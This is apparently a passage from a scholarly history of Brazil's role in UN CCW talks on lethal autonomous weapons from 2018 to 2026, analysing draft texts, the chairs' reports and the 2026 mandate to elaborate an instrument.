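For all other weapons with autonomous functions, the two governments would impose duties on the operator. The weapon would operate only within set limits of place and time, and the operator would have to understand and approve the setting. The weapon could not change its mission parameters unless a person confirmed the change. The operator would have to supervise it constantly, be able to interrupt it and switch it off, and check that any automatic shut-off works. States would have to investigate and punish violations. When reviewing new weapons, they would refuse authorisation unless they were fully certain of, among other things, a weapon's reliability and foreseeable effects.

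The anti-tank shell that the group discussed in 2018 meets the limits on space and time. But nobody can call it back after release, so it would fail the duty of constant supervision unless its owners could rely on the proviso that operators must be able to intervene "where necessary". Negotiators would still have had to decide what "where necessary" meant, but that question is much narrower than the one Brazil's 2018 text left them. The demand for full certainty is less reasonable. No army is fully certain that its ordinary artillery is reliable, so a reviewer who took the rule literally could not approve any weapon.

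### Ethics beyond the law

In September 2021 the seven states submitted a paper on ethics alone. They distinguished whether an army *can* lawfully use a weapon from whether it *should* use it at all, and argued that ethics, too, requires limits on autonomy. They wrote that a weapon without meaningful human control would violate human dignity as well as the law. Their earlier joint paper dealt with consensus recommendations for the group, including a responsible human chain of command.

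The difference between the legal objection and the argument from dignity matters because engineers might one day overcome the first. If a machine could tell soldiers from civilians better than people do, the argument from distinction would count in its favour. The argument from dignity would still apply, because it concerns who decides on a killing and how, whatever the error rate. The United States replied that autonomous weapons could sometimes improve ethical standards by being more accurate and by protecting troops. The two sides disagreed about whether fewer wrongful deaths can make up for not having a person decide on each killing. A government could reasonably hold either view, and more weapons testing would not settle the disagreement.

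Chile and Mexico kept the distinction in 2022, when they wrote that ethics must not merely inform the legal analysis. But the argument from dignity is hard to limit. In September 2021, according to Human Rights Watch, Brazil, Chile and Mexico called for a ban on weapons that make life-and-death decisions. Read literally, this ban would cover any autonomous attack on a crewed vehicle. That includes an attack by a ship's automatic defences on an approaching aircraft, which Brazil had seemed ready to allow a year earlier. The 2022 list of prohibitions contains no separate ban of this kind. It also omits a ban on weapons that target people, which a group of ten states, including Argentina and the Philippines, wanted.

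The later texts are clearly better than Brazil's 2020 papers on which weapons they cover and what operators must do. Chile and Mexico wanted "technology neutral" rules, so their version applies whether or not a weapon learns and does not distinguish between defence and attack. It also names the weapons to ban, which Brazil had not done. The partners gave much more weight to human rights law, which also applies outside war. In September 2021, Brazil told the group that this law belonged at "the core" of their work. But the 2022 version has no international verification or review meetings. It relies on each state's own weapons reviews and courts, although Austria had complained in Rio that governments usually keep those reviews secret.

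### The deadlock of December 2021

The group met for twenty days between August and December 2021, more than in any earlier year. Bruun's *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems* describes growing support for a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. Delegates seemed close to agreeing to prohibit weapons that no one can use lawfully. They did not agree to ban unpredictable weapons or weapons without meaningful human control, the two bans that mattered most in the joint papers. Canada, Israel, the United States and others kept the term "human control" out of the recommendations. France, Japan, Russia and the United States argued that humanitarian law doesn't explicitly require human involvement, and that handing some tasks to machines might help armies obey it.

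Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve, the Belgian ambassador chairing the talks, suggested as a compromise that the Review Conference record the group's progress in a political declaration, then give the group a new mandate to work towards an "instrument" on regulating the weapons. Brazil, Chile and Mexico wanted the declaration to go beyond the 2019 guiding principles, and they wanted the new mandate to provide for negotiations on binding law. India, Turkey and the United States thought the draft declaration went too far and did not reflect language that everyone had accepted. The United States, which was promoting a code of conduct, also objected that the word "instrument" might prejudge the outcome in favour of a treaty. Russia rejected the whole plan. It would accept at most a non-binding manual or compendium, and wanted to renew the 2019 mandate unchanged.

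On 8 December the group adopted a report with almost no substance and no recommendation for a new mandate. The passages Pecsteen had intended for the declaration became a chairperson's summary, which carried less weight. Many delegations considered Russia a major obstacle, according to Bruun, and its position was certainly the most rigid. But India, Turkey and the United States had also rejected the draft, so the declaration would have been in trouble even without Russia's opposition.

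At the Review Conference the following week, the parties accepted a mandate to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", with ten days of meetings in 2022. Most delegations had wanted fifteen or twenty. In *Killer Robots* (2021), Human Rights Watch counted 40 states, including Brazil, that supported new law. Before the conference, it had urged them to negotiate elsewhere if the parties failed to agree on a mandate for a treaty.

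Brazil chose to stay in the CCW. On 17 December Switzerland (2021) spoke for sixteen states, including Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Germany, and told the conference that the end of the group's work had "disappointed us deeply". They warned other governments not to abuse the consensus rule and said it should be invoked only when "all other avenues are exhausted". They also conceded that states had not necessarily agreed on which weapons to regulate, or how, and promised to keep working on both questions in the CCW.

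## Brazil as chair of the expert group and as coalition builder, 2022 to 2026

The December 2021 Review Conference ended without choosing a new chair for the expert group. On 11 February 2022 the parties chose Ambassador Flávio Soares Damico, Brazil's representative to the Conference on Disarmament, by a silence procedure, in which a proposal passes unless a state objects before a deadline. He held the post for two years. A chair writes the drafts that delegates argue over and decides how the meetings run, but can't overrule a state that objects.

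### Damico's first year

Russia invaded Ukraine less than two weeks after Damico's appointment. When the group met on 7 March, most delegations condemned the invasion, as Boulanin recounts in the Stockholm institute's review of the year. Russia wanted to postpone the session, partly because sanctions had kept some of its experts from flying directly to Geneva. After two days of argument over whether and how to proceed, Damico made the rest of the week informal. The usual rules of procedure don't apply to informal meetings, which left Russia with less to object to. Delegates discussed each other's written proposals while the Russians mostly stayed silent. Damico held more informal meetings in April and June.

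The group still needed a formal session to adopt a report. In July Damico presented a draft with possible limits on the design and use of autonomous weapons, and an explanation of what humanitarian law requires of the people who use them. Boulanin describes the debate as generally constructive, but Russia, Cuba and to some extent India objected to most of the text and spent much of their time on procedure. Russia also tried to expel the campaigners from the room, but Damico let them stay, according to *Road to nowhere* (Acheson, 2022).

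The delegates adopted a report only after deleting nearly all of its substance. The *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) lists the kinds of proposal they had heard, from a treaty to no new measures at all. They agreed on two points that were already law, that a state is responsible for its internationally wrongful acts and that people who plan and conduct attacks must obey humanitarian law. They also promised to "intensify" their consideration of the proposals in 2023. The International Committee of the Red Cross praised Damico's "tireless efforts" but said the conclusions offered no direction on effective measures.

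### Fifteen proposals and a different kind of ban

When the group met again in March 2023, Damico had fifteen proposals before him, ten from 2022 and five new ones. States disagreed mainly over whether existing law is enough. Britain, Russia and a group led by the United States thought it was, and their 2022 papers focused on voluntary measures to help armies comply. Argentina and ten partners had drafted a sixth protocol, and Chile and Mexico had submitted elements of a treaty. China and a group of eight European states favoured the two-tier approach without insisting on a treaty. The new papers included a treaty proposal from Pakistan and draft articles from the United States and several allies.

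Damico (2023), in *Closing remarks of the Chair*, counted 57 speakers on how to characterise the weapon and only 20 on accountability, and blamed the decline partly on exhaustion. He acknowledged that some delegations feared a ban would stigmatise new technology. To address this concern, he suggested that states commit not to develop or use systems that people cannot control or supervise, rather than keep trying to prohibit a category of weapon. For other systems, they would commit to limits on targets, duration, area and scale.

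The two approaches have much the same legal effect, because a state that promises never to use uncontrollable weapons has accepted a ban on them. The advantage of a promise is that negotiators don't first have to agree on a list of forbidden machines. The promise also resembles the duty of human control that Brazil had proposed in 2018, though Damico's version covered development as well. But it could help only with governments that objected to the form of a ban, since those that wanted no new obligations had as much reason to reject a promise.

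### The report of May 2023

Damico's draft for the May session, *Report of the 2023 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2023), was more cautious than his suggestion in March. It would have barred states from deploying or using a weapon if they could not anticipate and control its effects "in the circumstances of their use". It would also have required states to take measures, "where appropriate", to limit a weapon's targets, duration, area and scale, and to make it sufficiently predictable, understandable and traceable. The people responsible would have had to be able to interrupt or disable it "where feasible".

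*Convention on Conventional Weapons runs out of road* (2023), by the campaign now called Stop Killer Robots, reports that fifty-two states supported the draft in a joint statement. After the formal meeting ended on Thursday 18 May, Damico invited selected states to informal talks on the text, which continued through Friday. Russia again asked him to remove the campaigners. This time he agreed, and he also removed the ICRC, although many states objected. The delegates finished at about one in the morning.

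The adopted text, printed in French as *Rapport du Groupe d'experts gouvernementaux sur les technologies émergentes* (2023), has three main conclusions: humanitarian law continues to apply fully, states must not use weapons "incapable of being used in compliance with international humanitarian law", and states need to retain control over autonomous weapons to comply with the law. Article 36's *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles* (2023) quotes the English wording of the second conclusion. A further paragraph requires states to meet their legal obligations throughout a weapon's life. If necessary, they should limit its targets, duration, area and scale, and train its operators.

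Stop Killer Robots called the report meaningless and the rule on unlawful weapons a tautology. The campaigners were right about the rule. Suppose an army has a munition that attacks anything shaped like a military truck. Using it in an empty desert might be lawful, so it isn't "incapable" of lawful use, and the adopted sentence doesn't forbid firing it into a town full of delivery vans. Other rules of humanitarian law probably do, but they existed before the group met. Damico's draft would have required the army to ask whether it could anticipate and control the effects in that town.

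The campaigners also argued that the paragraph on limits weakens existing law by leaving the limits to each government. Acheson (2023), in *Time to Leave the CCW Chatbox*, likewise complained of caveats that turn commitments into suggestions. This criticism is less convincing, because the paragraph opens with a firm duty to comply with the law, and listing optional ways to comply doesn't cancel that duty. Damico's own draft also had many caveats.

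The sentence on control is the strongest evidence that the report achieved something. In 2021, Canada, Israel, the United States and others had kept "human control" out of the group's recommendations. Now every delegation accepted that the law requires control of some kind, although the sentence omits the word "human" and the delegates did not settle how much control is enough. It was a small step that a government could accept without changing anything its army does.

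The text was so weak because the consensus rule allowed Russia alone to block anything stronger. But Damico could still have preserved stronger wording in a chair's summary, as his predecessor, Marc Pecsteen, had done in 2021 when he could not get agreement. Damico's draft provided for such a summary as an annex. The adopted report, which Russia accepted, does not include one and omits the text that 52 states had supported.

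The Brazilian chair had more success with his draft's recommendation that the group next develop "a single set of measures". In the adopted report, the delegates left the mandate to the parties' meeting in November, where the parties gave the group until 2026 to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* quotes the mandate. This did not commit anyone to a treaty, but it gave the next chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, almost three years to work on one text.

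### Brazil speaks for itself again

While Damico was chair, no national or joint paper named Brazil as a sponsor, not even the treaty elements it had first written with Chile and Mexico. The most likely explanation is the chair's neutrality, although neither the group's reports nor Boulanin, who tabulates the sponsors for 2022, makes this link. Similarly, the Netherlands co-sponsored the European paper of 2022 but, after a Dutch ambassador took the chair, did not join a similar European paper in 2024 or the joint statement that Brazil organised in 2025.

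Brazil said little in those years, but in late 2023 it voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. In its explanation of vote, Brazil (2023) said the Geneva process "might benefit from fresher views coming from a wider audience" and referred to a "so-called Group of Experts". The description was surprisingly sour, given that Brazil's own ambassador was chairing the group.

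In March 2024 Brazil submitted its first paper since leaving the chair. According to its full title, listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2024), the paper proposes an engineering standard for robots as a "building block" for confidence-building measures. The standard comes from the IEEE, an international association of engineers, and is an ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines concepts and the relations between them. With a shared vocabulary, two governments could at least tell whether they meant the same thing when they reported that an operator "supervised" a weapon. The idea follows on from the conferences with industry in Brazil's 2020 roadmap. It could make weapons reviews easier to compare, but it can't establish which weapons are acceptable.

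The General Assembly had asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on autonomous weapons, but the resulting report by the United Nations (2024) contains no reply from Brazil. Brazil was also not among the twenty states, including Chile, that had by then endorsed the summary of a conference Austria held in Vienna in April 2024. In October, however, it joined Austria, Mexico and thirteen other states in sponsoring that year's draft resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024).

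### The coalition of 2025

In den Bosch called his draft the "rolling text" because he revised it after each round of comments. He presented it in 2024 on the understanding that no part was agreed until the whole text was, so delegations could discuss a paragraph without committing to it. But this also meant nobody knew how many states would accept the result.

In September 2025 Brazil drafted a statement with Ireland, Norway and Switzerland and read it to the group on behalf of 39 parties, itself included. In Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), the signatories called the rolling text unfinished but a "sufficient basis for negotiations", and said they were ready to begin. They praised its two-tier structure and its provisions on human responsibility. They said any differences that remained when the mandate ended could be left to the negotiators.

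That last point was the most useful because it answered the old complaint that negotiations were premature while delegates still disagreed about definitions. The campaigners had made the same argument in 2018, when France and Germany preferred a political declaration. Now France and Germany were making it too. Chile and Mexico also signed the statement, which called for negotiations "within the CCW", although Boulanin reports that by 2022 both thought the CCW had reached a dead end.

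To attract so many states, Brazil left out the words "legally binding". The statement calls for negotiations on "an instrument", which could be a treaty or something weaker. But in a separate paper that November, Brazil (2025) restated its own commitment to a legally binding instrument and described the rolling text as a sound basis for negotiating one.

Brazil also accepted new language on control, although in 2020 it had put control ahead of judgment. The 39 parties welcomed "growing convergence" around "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase includes both terms from the old dispute with Washington, and "context-appropriate" allows for less human involvement in some situations than in others. That was not a large concession for Brazil, whose 2020 papers had allowed more autonomy in defence than in attack. But the phrase is loose enough that an army could claim the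 appropriate amount of control over a fast-moving attack is close to none.

Brazil kept its old wording in its own speeches and seems to have accepted the new phrase as a concession needed to build a coalition. In the First Committee in October, it said that the use of force must always be subject to "meaningful human control and oversight", and that states could not delegate accountability for life-and-death decisions to algorithms.

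Reaching Critical Will reported that the parties' annual meeting in November lasted 31 minutes and had no general debate. Brazil complained that this was the third year in a row without substantive discussion. The drafters, joined by Belgium, therefore circulated their statement as a working paper, now on behalf of 42 parties (Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland, 2025). Angola, Hungary, Mozambique and Nigeria had been added to the list, and Malawi was no longer on it.

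The 42 states make up about a third of the CCW's membership. They include countries as different as Pakistan and Iceland, but not the United States, Russia, China, India or Israel. Support still grew, and by August 2026 Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 parties, just over half of the membership, that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the text.

### The text of September 2026

The group held its last session under its mandate from 31 August to 4 September 2026. On the final day In den Bosch explained how the delegates had characterised autonomous weapons, a question they had discussed since 2014. According to the United Nations transcript, which was generated by speech-recognition software, he said that the characterisation depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or primary function. A system counts if it can itself select which objects to attack within a category of targets.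 The delegates distinguished such a category from a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation, which the people planning the attack have themselves determined.

This helps classify Karl Chang's tank-hunting missile, which the Pentagon classes differently from one attack to the next. If the missile can search an area and choose among the tanks it finds, it apparently counts as an autonomous weapon even when the operator picks the tank. Brazil had wanted to add learning to the definition in 2020, but In den Bosch did not mention it, so a munition with a fixed list of radar signals would probably count too.

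The delegates disagreed about the purpose of the text. Türkiye said it would join the consensus only on the understanding that the elements created no new legal obligations. In its view, "must" restated each state's existing duties, and the references to control and judgment set no new standard. It also repeated that the group's work should not become the basis for a legally binding instrument, which Brazil wanted it to be.

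The group adopted its report by consensus that Friday, In den Bosch told the committee preparing the Review Conference (United Nations, 2026). This was more than Pecsteen or Damico had achieved, because the delegates had agreed on a detailed set of elements rather than a few general conclusions. But Türkiye's statement suggests that some agreed because the text was not binding.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

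The Review Conference opened on 16 November and ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday the 21st. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. Russia's objection to the rules of procedure also forced the conference to cancel some formal meetings. Diplomats spent much of the last night arguing over a few words.

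The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, said in AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that the 128 parties had agreed to "launch the elaboration of an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems" over the next two years. He explained that some countries had rejected the word "negotiate", so the parties settled on "elaborate". The agreement leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding. Thöni expected the talks to establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which states can regulate, so the two-tier approach remains the starting point.

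The use of "elaborate" is a less serious loss than it sounds, because the committee that the General Assembly set up in 2019 to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime produced a treaty. The expert group's mandates for 2022 and 2023 also used the word, but only for "possible measures". In 2021 the United States had objected even to the word "instrument", but in 2026 it accepted a process whose declared purpose is to write one.

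The mandate's lack of a commitment to binding law matters more. Brazil had asked for such a commitment since 2018 and repeated the request a year before the conference. By joining the consensus, it accepted a mandate that allowed the parties to spend two years on a political declaration. Stop Killer Robots called the result "watered-down", while a diplomat from a country that supports new law told Reuters that it was "disappointing but could have been much worse". Brazil had little to gain from blocking the deal, since that would have left the parties without even this mandate. But the new talks will also need consensus, so Russia, the United States or Israel can still block a treaty in 2028.
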